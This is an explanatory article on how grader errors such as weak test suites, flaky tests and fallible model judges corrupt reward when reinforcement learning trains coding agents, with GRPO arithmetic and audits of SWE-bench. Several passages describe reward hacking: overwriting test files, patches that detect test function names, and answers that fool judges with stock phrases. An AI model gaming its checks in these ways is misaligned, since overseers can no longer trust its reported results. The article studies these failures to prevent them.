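# False positives, weak test suites and flaky graders as corrupted reward in reinforcement learning of AI agents

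## How an automatic grade becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. AI developers use this method to turn large language models into agents, which take many steps on their own, such as reading files, running commands and editing code, before they hand in a result. The method needs many scores. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report from the Chinese company DeepSeek that popularised the approach for reasoning problems, describes a training run with about five million attempts. People cannot grade work that quickly, so a program does it.

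That program is called the grader, or the verifier in many papers. It may be a test suite, an answer checker or another language model. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over its possible outputs. A rollout is one complete attempt at one task.

Graders sometimes accept wrong work (a false positive) or reject correct work (a false negative). The rates of these errors determine how much information a grade carries on average, but the harm begins with individual grades, and the steps from one grade to a change in the model are few enough to work through by hand.

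### One coding task, from issue to reward

Django, a Python framework for building websites, checks new usernames against a pattern. A user reported that the pattern accepted names ending in a line break. That report (the "issue") became a task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems that expert engineers had reviewed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the issue and its fix. The fix changes two lines in one file, replacing the `$` at the end of each line's pattern with `\Z`. In Python, `$` also matches just before a final line break, while `\Z` matches only at the very end. A human-written fix that comes with a task, like this one, is called the reference patch.

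The agent gets the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix, but not the reference patch or the tests. It can browse and edit files, run the code and write its own tests. When it submits, the training system saves its changes as a patch, applies that patch to the original repository and runs the hidden tests.

Some of those tests, called fail-to-pass tests, fail on the old code and must pass on the new code. For the username bug, one such test would give the validator a name with a trailing line break and check that it is rejected. The others, called pass-to-pass or regression tests, already pass and must keep passing, so that the agent cannot fix one thing by breaking another. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this the standard recipe for training software agents.

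*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for such tasks. Its average task has an issue of 195 words, a codebase of 438,000 lines, a reference patch of about 33 lines and about 121 tests. Only nine of those tests on average are fail-to-pass tests, which check whether the agent fixed the reported problem, and a few tasks with very many of them raise that average. In 60% of the tasks, there is exactly one. The other tests check that the agent did not break the rest of the program.

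Training pipelines add their own rules to this scheme. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that early in training about 20% of rollouts ran out of time or steps before the agent submitted anything. All of these received a reward of 0, though roughly a quarter already contained a working fix. The team changed the rule so that the system submits whatever is in the repository at the cutoff and gives half the reward if it passes. They also drop any rollout whose container (the agent's isolated software environment) fails to start, since a zero there would reflect a broken machine rather than the agent's performance.

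### Why the tests fit the fix better than the issue

SWE-bench grades AI models with tests taken from 12 popular Python projects, which were not written for that purpose. Jimenez and colleagues began with about 90,000 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from these projects. They kept those that the project had merged, that resolved an issue, and that also changed the project's test files. From these, they kept only the tasks where at least one test failed without the rest of the change and passed with it, which left 2,294. The same person therefore probably contributed both the fix and the tests, and knew the solution when writing the tests.

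This is sensible for a human project, because the tests only have to confirm one particular change. When the same tests grade every solution an agent might try, they can reject correct solutions and accept wrong ones. Correct solutions can fail because the tests depend on details of the original fix. In a task from the code checker pylint, OpenAI found that the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails with an import error. Wrong solutions can pass because a contributor who knows that the fix is right has little reason to write tests against wrong fixes that no colleague would propose, even though a policy in training will propose many of them.

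### Answer checkers, judges and what builders worry about

Outside software repair, the simplest grader is an answer checker. For mathematics problems in *DeepSeek-R1*, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and a rule compared it with the known answer. Even a checker this simple can reject a correct answer. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, give the example of a checker that compares strings of text, which would reject 1/e² − 1/6 if the answer key has (6 − e²)/(6e²), although the two are equal.

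When no rule can grade the output, as in much legal or financial work, developers use a language model as a judge, often with a rubric, which is a written list of grading criteria. Judges can also replace tests. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) trained a model on code repairs and used another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to score the patches, because most came without an environment in which to run them. DeepSeek, however, did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because its team had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale training, a behaviour known as reward hacking. The team did use them for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

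People who build training tasks share that worry. In the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain's *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* draws on interviews with 18 people at AI labs and at startups that sell tasks to them. Interviewees repeatedly named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. One said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked." Builders said that they rarely get a grader right the first time, and that maintaining quality while producing more tasks is the main bottleneck. A task typically costs $200 to $2,000, and one company estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so a bad grader can waste more money than the task cost. Some interviewees sell quality control, and anonymous interviews cannot show how often graders fail, but they do show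 where experienced builders expect trouble.

### From grades to advantages

A training algorithm uses the grade to change the policy. Much of the work on coding agents uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, or a close variant. GRPO compares rollouts with one another, so it doesn't need the second network that older methods train to estimate how well the policy should do on a task.

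For each task, the policy produces a group of G rollouts. DeepSeek used 16 for its R1 models, and Song and colleagues used 4. The grader assigns each one a reward, r₁ to r_G. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each rollout:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. The advantage measures how much better or worse a rollout scored than its group's average. Every token (a word or piece of a word) that the policy produced in the rollout gets the same advantage. The update makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the advantage's size. A clipping rule limits how much one batch can change the policy.

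If a grader correctly gives a reward of 1 to two rollouts in a group of eight and 0 to the other six, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each accepted rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each rejected one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. If the grader also mistakenly gives a 1 to rollout 3, which is wrong, the mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484, which changes all eight advantages.

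| Rollouts | The work | Advantage with correct grades | Advantage with one false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | correct | +1.73 | +1.29 |
| 3 | wrong | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| 4 to 8 | wrong | −0.58 | −0.77 |

The update should have made rollout 3 less likely, but it now reinforces it exactly as strongly as the two correct rollouts. Those two lose about a quarter of their advantage even though their grades are unchanged, and the push against the remaining five grows by about a third.

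The formula varies in its details, but the pattern stays the same. Some code uses the sample standard deviation, which makes every figure here about 6% smaller. Song and colleagues subtract the mean reward of the other rollouts in the group and don't divide by the standard deviation, so the mistake moves rollout 3 from −0.29 to +0.71.

The arithmetic cannot detect a bad grade. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced the method, acknowledged that existing algorithms rely fully on the reward signal even though it cannot always be reliable. It gave the example of a mathematical reasoning dataset in which about 20% of the labels were wrong, despite careful work by trained annotators.

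### Groups with identical grades

If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then gives the policy nothing to learn from, even if the rollouts differ a great deal in how well the agent went about debugging, as *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed by four measures that the signal from pass-or-fail rewards is strongest when about half the rollouts pass.

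A false positive therefore has the most effect where the policy is weakest. If all eight rollouts in a group are wrong and the grader rejects them all, the group has no effect. If the grader accepts one, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so all of the positive reinforcement on that task goes to wrong work. The effect is stronger in larger groups, and a lone success among 64 rollouts has an advantage of +7.9. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts before they would use a task, partly because a task with no successes may be impossible. If the only success is a false positive, the task meets that requirement because of its faulty grader.

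Rewarding partial success can reduce the number of silent groups, in which every attempt earns the same reward. *SETA* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, rewards the fraction of tests passed and adds a bonus of 0.2 for passing them all. This raised the share of tasks with any variation in reward from 49% to 86%. But when Xu and colleagues rewarded the plain fraction on repository tasks, training collapsed. They point to several imbalances in what the fraction counts. For example, most repository tests are regression tests, so an agent earns most of the reward by leaving working code alone and risks losing it by attempting the fix. *SETA* removes tests that do not check a stated goal of the task, which may explain the difference in results.

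### Reward as a corrupted channel

The idea of treating a faulty grade as corruption goes back to *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). The paper takes the usual mathematical model of an agent moving between states and splits the reward into a true reward, which reflects what the designers care about, and an observed reward, which the agent receives. A corruption function, which can differ from state to state, turns the true reward into the observed one. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned it a high observed reward even though it lost every race.

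They argued that this is a harder problem than ordinary noise, because the observed reward may be wrong even on average. The lagoon gave reward every time, so further laps could only confirm that the agent should stay there. They also proved that no agent can reliably do well without some assumption about the corruption. For any world, there is a possible second world where the true rewards are reversed and the corruption reverses them back. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so any behavior that does well in one does badly in the other.

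No real test suite is as bad as that, since graders mostly favour correct work. The theorem matters here because it shifts the question to which assumptions about the errors are justified. In a coding task, the true reward is whether the patch resolves the issue, the observed reward is the grade, and the corruption is whatever makes the two differ.

Corrupted reward has three main sources. First, tests can be incomplete or check the wrong behavior. Django has one username validator for ASCII names and another for Unicode names, and if the hidden tests tried only the first, a patch that left the second broken would earn full reward. Second, execution can be nondeterministic, so a test that depends on timing or the state of the machine can pass in one run and fail in the next on the same patch. Third, a language model used as a grader can make mistakes, and its verdict can change with the wording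 of its instructions or the order of the answers.

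## What false-positive and false-negative rates measure

A grader that accepts everything never rejects correct work, and a grader that rejects everything never accepts wrong work. It therefore takes at least two numbers to describe how a grader errs. Suppose that someone with perfect judgement has labelled every rollout correct or wrong. Comparing those labels with the grades gives four quantities:

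- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the number of wrong rollouts that the grader accepts, divided by the number of all wrong rollouts.
- The false-negative rate (FNR) is the number of correct rollouts that it rejects, divided by the number of all correct rollouts.
- Precision is the number of correct rollouts that it accepts, divided by the number of all accepted rollouts.
- Youden's J is 1 − FPR − FNR.

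The statistician W. J. Youden proposed J in 1950 for medical tests. For a grader, J is the acceptance rate for correct work minus the acceptance rate for wrong work. If accepted work earns a reward of 1 and rejected work earns 0, J is also the difference in average reward between correct and wrong work. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses J to describe noisy graders. A perfect grader has a J of 1. When J is 0, the grader accepts wrong work as often as correct work, and when J is below 0, it accepts wrong work more often.

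A grader can have high accuracy and still be useless. If 90% of a policy's rollouts are correct, a grader that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, but its Youden's J (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) is 0.

### The same grader with a weak and a strong policy

Precision depends on the policy as well as the grader. If p is the share of rollouts that are correct, then

precision = p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR]

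If a grader with an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 10% scores 1,000 rollouts from a policy that is right 5% of the time, it accepts 45 of the 50 correct rollouts and 95 of the 950 wrong ones. Only 45 of the 140 accepted rollouts are correct, a precision of 32%. If the policy is right half the time, the same grader accepts 450 correct rollouts and 50 wrong ones, and precision is 90%.

| Correct share of all rollouts | Correct share of accepted rollouts (precision) | Correct share of rejected rollouts |
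|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 90% | 99% | 50% |

In every row, the grader misgrades 10% of rollouts and has a J of 0.8. But most of the rollouts it accepts are wrong while the policy is weak, and half of those it rejects are correct once the policy is strong.

A precision of 32% is a severe problem if developers train a model to imitate the accepted rollouts, because about two thirds of those examples will be wrong. GRPO is less affected because it also uses the rejected rollouts. With the weak policy, the average reward is 0.14. A correct rollout receives 0.9 on average, which is 0.76 above that mean, and a wrong one receives 0.1, which is 0.04 below it. The average update therefore still pushes the policy in the right direction. Training can still go wrong, however, if the 95 wrong rollouts that were accepted have something in common that the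 policy can learn.

J weights false positives and false negatives equally, so graders with the same J can differ greatly in precision. A grader with an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 0 has a J of 0.8, and so does one with the rates swapped. For the policy that is right 5% of the time, the first grader has a precision of 21% and the second has a precision of 100%. Reports of J should therefore include both rates.

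### Rollouts, tasks and selected samples

Published grading error rates often look comparable even though they have different denominators. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6-sol twice on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the benchmark's tests accepted 805 of the 1,000 rollouts. An AI auditor then looked for requirements that each accepted patch might violate and wrote tests for them. It kept only tests that the reference patch passes, and a second AI agent removed any that demanded something the issue didn't ask for. Of the accepted rollouts, 61 failed the remaining tests.

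The 61 wrong rollouts that the grader accepted are 6.1% of all rollouts and 7.6% of accepted rollouts. The FPR is the share of wrong rollouts that the grader accepts, so it depends on how many rollouts were wrong. If all 195 rejected rollouts were wrong, there were 256 wrong rollouts in total and the FPR is 24%. If 95 of the rejected rollouts were correct, there were 161 and the FPR is 38%. Any wrong patch that the auditor missed would raise it further. A strong policy produces few wrong rollouts, so a grader can accept a large fraction of them even when nearly everything it accepts is correct.

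*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined rollouts that had passed their tests and that developers had then used to train an open coding agent. Among 873 whose patches differed from the reference patch, an AI reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. A second AI reviewer was harsher, and at least one of the two judged 10.5% to be wrong. These figures are again shares of accepted work, so they don't measure how many wrong patches the tests caught.

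Counting tasks instead of rollouts gives much larger numbers. A test suite is weak if at least one wrong patch can pass it, however unlikely any policy is to write that patch. Auditors can't check every possible patch, so they report the share of tasks that are exploitable, meaning that they found a wrong solution that earns full reward. That share grows with the effort they put in. When Rajan had one AI model attack 49 tasks, 22.4% were exploitable. With a stronger model and the same tests, the share averaged 57.8% over three runs, and 35 of the 49 tasks were exploitable in at least one run. Rajan's criterion is also loose, because it counts any passing patch that behaves differently from the reference patch on some input. With the stronger model, only 21.8% of tasks had a passing patch that differed on an input the issue mentions.

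Repeated attempts alone can raise the number of tasks found to be exploitable. If each attempt at a task has a 2% chance of producing a wrong patch that passes, 64 independent attempts have a 73% chance of producing at least one. This matters for training because a policy makes many attempts at every task. Still, the share of exploitable tasks isn't a substitute for a false-positive rate, since a policy may never write the patch that a determined attacker found.

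The way tasks are selected for an audit can distort the numbers even more. OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4% of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, but it chose those tasks because its model o3 did not solve them consistently. Tests that reject correct work make models fail, so they are unusually common in a sample of failures. The flawed tasks, about 82 in all, make up at least 16% of the full benchmark, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, are flawed. The 59.4% and 30% figures therefore don't show that flaws are half as common in the newer benchmark.

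### Random and systematic errors

Even a correctly computed FPR doesn't show which wrong rollouts the grader accepts. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the work is correct. An experimenter can produce random errors by flipping each grade with a fixed probability. A systematic error depends on the task or the output, as when a grader accepts any answer that contains a certain keyword.

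Under random error, the FPR and FNR stay constant as the policy changes, because they don't depend on what the policy does. Under systematic error, they can change a lot even if the grader stays the same. For example, a grader might judge everything correctly except that it accepts any wrong answer beginning with "Certainly". If 1% of the policy's wrong answers begin that way, the FPR is 1%. If training raises that share to 90%, the FPR rises to 90%, and the low rate measured before training no longer applies.

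A grader's error rates can vary widely with the model and the problems it grades. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, describes a grader that worked without reference answers. Its FPR rose from 32% to 83% as the model whose answers it checked became stronger. This happened outside reinforcement learning, so the model had not been trained to fool the grader. Stronger models may simply make mistakes that are harder to spot. The same grader rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter, so an average FNR would not describe either group.

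An average error rate also doesn't show how errors cluster. An FNR of 10% might mean that every correct rollout has a one-in-ten chance of rejection, in which case most groups would still contain some accepted correct work. It might instead mean that the grader rejects every correct solution on one task in ten, perhaps because the answer key is wrong. On those tasks the policy either gets no signal or earns reward only for wrong answers, and sampling more rollouts doesn't help. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement of rule-based answer checkers in which the correlation between failures on the same task was 0.53 across groups of eight rollouts, although some of that correlation may come from tasks that are hard for every rollout.

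### Errors that rerunning can and cannot remove

Some grading errors vary between runs, while others recur every time. If a correct patch fails 10% of the time because of chance events on the machine, a majority vote over three independent runs cuts the failure rate to 2.8%. But if the test suite has no test for a bug, a patch with that bug passes on every run. Rerunning the grader can't remove or reveal this error, because agreement between runs only shows that the grader is consistent.

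A grading error can change from run to run and still be systematic, meaning that it depends on a property of the output. For example, a time limit on a busy machine may fail a patch on one run and pass it on the next, but it fails slow patches more often than fast ones. Voting works badly for this kind of error. If a correct but slow patch fails 60% of the time, a majority vote over three runs rejects it 65% of the time.

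### Four cases that are easy to misclassify

One of Yao and colleagues' examples comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of coding tasks that engineers wrote from scratch. The task involves assigning values to a list in steps, including backwards. The official tests only assign values from a separate list, so they accepted a patch that copies values one at a time straight into the original list. That patch fails when a list is assigned to its own reverse. It would turn [1, 2, 3] into [1, 2, 1] instead of [3, 2, 1], because it overwrites the 3 before reading it. This false positive is systematic and built into the grader. A policy can benefit from it without trying to exploit the tests, because copying values directly is a natural way to write the code and the reward never discourages it.

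Suppose a test starts two threads and passes only if a particular one finishes first. This test is flaky because it can pass and fail on the same code. When it fails a correct patch, the result is a false negative that a rerun may correct. It can also cause a false positive if it happens to pass and no other test would have caught the bug. These errors are random in the sense used here only if every correct patch has the same chance of failing and every wrong patch has the same chance of passing. If the order of the threads depends on how the patch is written, a policy could learn to add a short delay that makes the required thread finish first.

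Gupta and Joshi describe language-model judges that approve an answer consisting only of a single colon or a stock opening such as "Thought Process:". These false positives are systematic, and a policy can easily learn to produce them. A judge may give different verdicts when it grades the same answer twice, but voting won't necessarily fix the error. If the judge approves the phrase nine times out of ten, a majority vote over three verdicts approves it 97% of the time.

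If an agent replaces the test file with one that always passes, wrong work earns full reward and affects the advantages as any other false positive would. But the original tests would have rejected the patch if they had run, so this is tampering rather than an error in the tests. Gupta and Joshi likewise treat a policy's access to the grader as a separate way for errors to enter training. Measuring the original tests' false-positive rate on a fixed set of patches would not detect the tampering, and writing better tests would not prevent it, because the agent could overwrite those too. The remedy is to keep the grader where the agent cannot change it, or to restore the test files before grading.

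Whether a patch counts as a false positive depends on what happened to the grader, not on how dishonest the patch looks. In one of Rajan's examples, a patch inspects the chain of function calls that led to it and behaves differently if it finds either of two test functions there. The tests still run exactly as written and accept wrong work, so this is a false positive even though it looks like cheating. A test with a different name would catch it.

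### What counts as correct

All of these rates depend on a definition of correct work. Gupta and Joshi point out that in mathematics, a right answer reached through faulty steps is a true positive if only the answer matters and a false positive if the reasoning matters too. Similarly, correct software can mean code that works or code that a project would accept.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how much those two standards differ. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three Python projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. All five are well behind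 today's best models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests and asked them to review as usual but ignore missing tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough. METR adjusted for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks scores 50%. After the adjustment, the test-based scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' scores, compared with 34.9 points before it. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

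The gap looks real. It appeared in all three projects, and a similar one remained when METR counted as mergeable any patch that the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way there. Its size is less certain. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, which METR's confidence intervals don't include. Dividing by the baseline also assumes that reviewers are as unpredictable with AI patches as with human ones.

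METR's use of terms shows how easily these rates get mixed up. In an appendix, METR uses "false positive rate" for the share of test-passing patches that maintainers would merge, which is precision. METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. It calls the resulting 3.7% a false-negative rate, but the denominator should be correct patches, not issues with rejected patches. The 31 patches were also not a random sample, as they came from a pilot and a later check.

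Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for turning down a patch:

- **Core functionality:** the patch does not resolve the issue, or it has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch damages something elsewhere in the project.
- **Code quality:** the code is verbose, for example, or does not follow the project's conventions.

If the standard is function alone, a patch that passes the tests is a false positive only if it fails on core functionality or breaks other code. A working but badly written patch is a true positive, even if a maintainer would reject it. METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, listed missing documentation and formatting problems among the obstacles to merging, and tests of behaviour cannot detect either. The 24-point gap therefore overstates how often the tests accept broken code, although METR does report functional failures among the accepted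 patches. The mix of functional and quality problems also varied by model. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

The functional labels should also be treated with some caution, because the maintainers had no automated tests to run and judged largely by reading. Yao and colleagues required a runnable test for every claim that a rollout was wrong, and they refuted 7.6% of accepted rollouts on the same benchmark. Their model was newer and their sample covered all 12 projects, so the figures are not directly comparable, but much of the gap between 7.6% and one half probably comes from the choice of standard. A developer who wants mergeable code should count the badly written patches as false positives too, and needs a grader that checks more than whether the tests pass.

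## Test suites that pass wrong patches or fail right ones

When tests written to confirm one known fix are used to grade other patches, they can be too loose and accept wrong patches, or too strict and reject correct ones.

### A weak suite in miniature

Suppose a library has a function that removes repeated items from a list, but it only catches repeats that are next to each other:

```python
def unique(items):
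    result = []
    for item in items:
        if not result or item != result[-1]:
            result.append(item)
    return result
```

A user reports that `unique([1, 2, 1])` returns the list unchanged. The issue asks for a function that removes every repeat and keeps the remaining items in their original order. The maintainer fixes the bug by keeping a record of every item seen so far, and adds one test to the two that already exist:

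```python
assert unique([1, 2, 1]) == [1, 2]   # new, fails on the old code
assert unique([1, 1, 2]) == [1, 2]   # already passed
assert unique([]) == []              # already passed
```

An agent that has not seen these tests submits a shorter fix:

```python
def unique(items):
    return sorted(set(items))
```

A Python set holds each item only once but does not preserve order, and `sorted` then arranges the items from smallest to largest. All three tests pass, because the lists they expect happen to be in ascending order. But the patch turns `[3, 1, 3]` into `[1, 3]` instead of `[3, 1]`, which the issue rules out. One more test would catch it:

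```python
assert unique([3, 1, 3]) == [3, 1]
```

The maintainer had no reason to write this test, because the real fix never reorders anything.

Developers often judge a suite by its coverage, the share of lines that the tests run. Coverage would not have revealed this gap, since the tests run every line of the wrong patch. In other suites, the tests never run part of the change. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The task is to add a cache, but the tests check only error handling, so a cache whose read function always returns false and whose write function does nothing would pass.

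A grader can also pass wrong patches because it leaves out tests the project already has. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes PatchDiff, an audit of 877 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Running all the developers' available tests, instead of only the benchmark's selection, showed that 68 (7.8%) were wrong.

### Small inputs and slow programs

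Another agent might fix `unique` by checking whether each item is already in `result`. This always gives the right answer, but it compares each new item with every item kept so far. A list of 200,000 different items would need about 20 billion comparisons. A test with three items is too small to reveal the slowness, so the suite accepts the program even if the task sets a time limit.

The tests in early datasets of programming problems often passed programs that were wrong or too slow. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes a DeepMind system for programming contests, reports a manual check of APPS, a widely used dataset. The researchers picked 50 problems on which a small model had passed the tests and read one passing program for each. They found that 60% of the programs were wrong, and 70% were either wrong or too slow. The model had 10,000 attempts at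 each problem, which made lucky passes more likely, so these figures don't show how often the tests would accept a wrong program from a stronger model.

DeepMind's own dataset, CodeContests, was no better at first, as 62% of the programs its tests accepted were wrong. The team generated more tests by making small changes to existing inputs, such as altering a number or swapping two characters. They kept a changed input only if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it. They also dropped problems that still had too few tests from the splits used for evaluation. The share of accepted programs that were wrong fell to 4%, but 46% were still either wrong or too slow. This is probably because the contest website did not show test cases longer than about 400 characters in full, so the team mostly had short inputs to change, and the resulting tests were too short to catch many slow programs.

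### Writing wrong patches to find missing tests

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in the tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They used GPT-5 to write stronger tests, then ran these on patches that had passed the original ones. The patches came from the 30 highest-scoring systems on the public leaderboard at the end of 2025.

The method first targets code that the existing tests do not run. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, and writes additional tests. It then looks through the new tests for checks that only the reference patch would pass, such as one that requires the exact wording of an error message, and makes them more general. Next, a program traces which lines in the same function or class influence the changed lines or depend on them. GPT-5 then writes tests for any of these lines that the tests still do not run.

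The next step targets code that the tests run but do not check properly, as in the `unique` example. For each task, GPT-5 writes up to two plausible wrong patches, each of which must pass the original tests. Three language-model votes decide whether each patch is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the reference patch. If a wrong patch passes the improved suite, GPT-5 adds a test that rejects it and that the reference patch passes. Some patches turn out to be equivalent to the reference patch, and if the suite rejects one of those, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

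One of the wrong patches was for astropy, an astronomy library. Astropy reads a file format in which "NO", in any mix of capital and small letters, marks a missing value. The patch accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and the original tests covered only the first two spellings.

On 251 of the 500 tasks (50.2%), at least one patch that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 previously passing patches (19.8%). The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth, and the average score fell by 14.6 percentage points.

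GPT-5's initial tests alone exposed most of the gaps, rejecting patches on 190 tasks. Targeting lines the tests had not run raised this only to 198, while writing wrong patches raised it to 251, so coverage is evidently a poor guide to where a suite is weak. An earlier method, UTBoost, also used a language model to write extra tests but strengthened the tests for only 10 of the same 500 tasks. A suite that passes one audit may therefore still be weak.

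Harder tasks did not have better tests. Yu and colleagues also examined 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where the best system in their comparison scored only 45.9%. The new tests rejected previously accepted patches on 97 of these tasks (64.7%).

Two of the researchers examined 100 rejected patches from SWE-bench Verified to see what the original tests had missed. They attributed 47 of the rejections to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. In one Django task, the "Save as new" button should appear for any administrator with permission to add objects. An agent's patch also required permission to change existing objects. The patch passed because none of the original tests covered a user who could add objects but not change them.

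### Do the stronger tests reject correct patches?

GPT-5 had the reference patch when it wrote the tests, so its tests might reject correct patches that work differently. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found this problem in 53 of them. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying certain binary data. The reference patch shortened the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test required every patch to do the same, although the issue sets no limit.

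The researchers revised or removed the faulty checks before calculating the results above. They also reported that without the 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2% of those that had passed, across 206 tasks. Faulty checks therefore can't account for most of the rejections, but the 53 tasks account for 501 of the 2,184, almost a quarter, so the total depends a good deal on how well the researchers corrected those tests.

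Yu and colleagues call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues point out that this figure counts tasks with a faulty new test rather than correct patches that the tests reject. Measuring the false-negative rate would require a set of patches already known to be correct. The review of 100 rejected patches can't provide the rate either, because it sorted them by type of error and had no category for correct patches.

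Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One Django task requires changing how the framework passes a database password to another program. The reference patch converts the password to text first, but 25 agent patches do not. All 25 passed the original tests, which used only text passwords, but fail a new test with a numeric password. The conversion is sensible because Python requires text at that point, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords.

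PatchDiff's researchers examined 77 patches that behaved differently from the reference patch on some input. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Yao and colleagues reported 7.6% for the same benchmark, much lower than 19.8%, probably in part because they excluded tests that checked for more than the issue specified. Their newer model may also have written better patches.

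The 19.8% figure is therefore best treated as a high estimate of the share of accepted patches that were wrong. The finding that around half of the suites are weak is probably more reliable, because a suite is weak if even one of its rejected patches is truly wrong.

### Tests that require unstated details

Tests can also fail correct patches. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reported that the original benchmark's tests were often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified.

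In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had audited the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had found material flaws in 59.4% of them. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. OpenAI classed the tests as "narrow" in 35.5% of the 138 tasks because they required a particular implementation, and as "wide" in 18.8% because they checked functions that the task description did not mention. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other problems.

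The tests for the pylint task pylint-4551 are narrow because they require a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the issue. The issue is a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws class diagrams, to show the data types that programmers have written in their code. A patch could produce perfect diagrams and still earn a reward of 0, because Python can't load the test file without a function of that name, so none of its tests run.

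The tests for sympy-18199 check behavior that the issue doesn't mention. SymPy, a mathematics library, has a function called `nthroot_mod` that looks for numbers *x* whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. The issue reports that the function leaves out the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. A patch that adds this solution resolves the issue. However, the original pull request fixed three issues, with changes that included support for values of *p* that are not prime, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often made the requested fix and then failed the tests for the other two.

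A test can also turn an arbitrary choice into a requirement. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a Django task about a date field that crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The test requires the code to return exactly "0-0-0". A patch could reasonably return the submitted values instead, as the field already does for other invalid dates, but it would fail.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

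After the February audit, OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead. By July 2026, OpenAI had audited that benchmark too and withdrawn the recommendation. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews.

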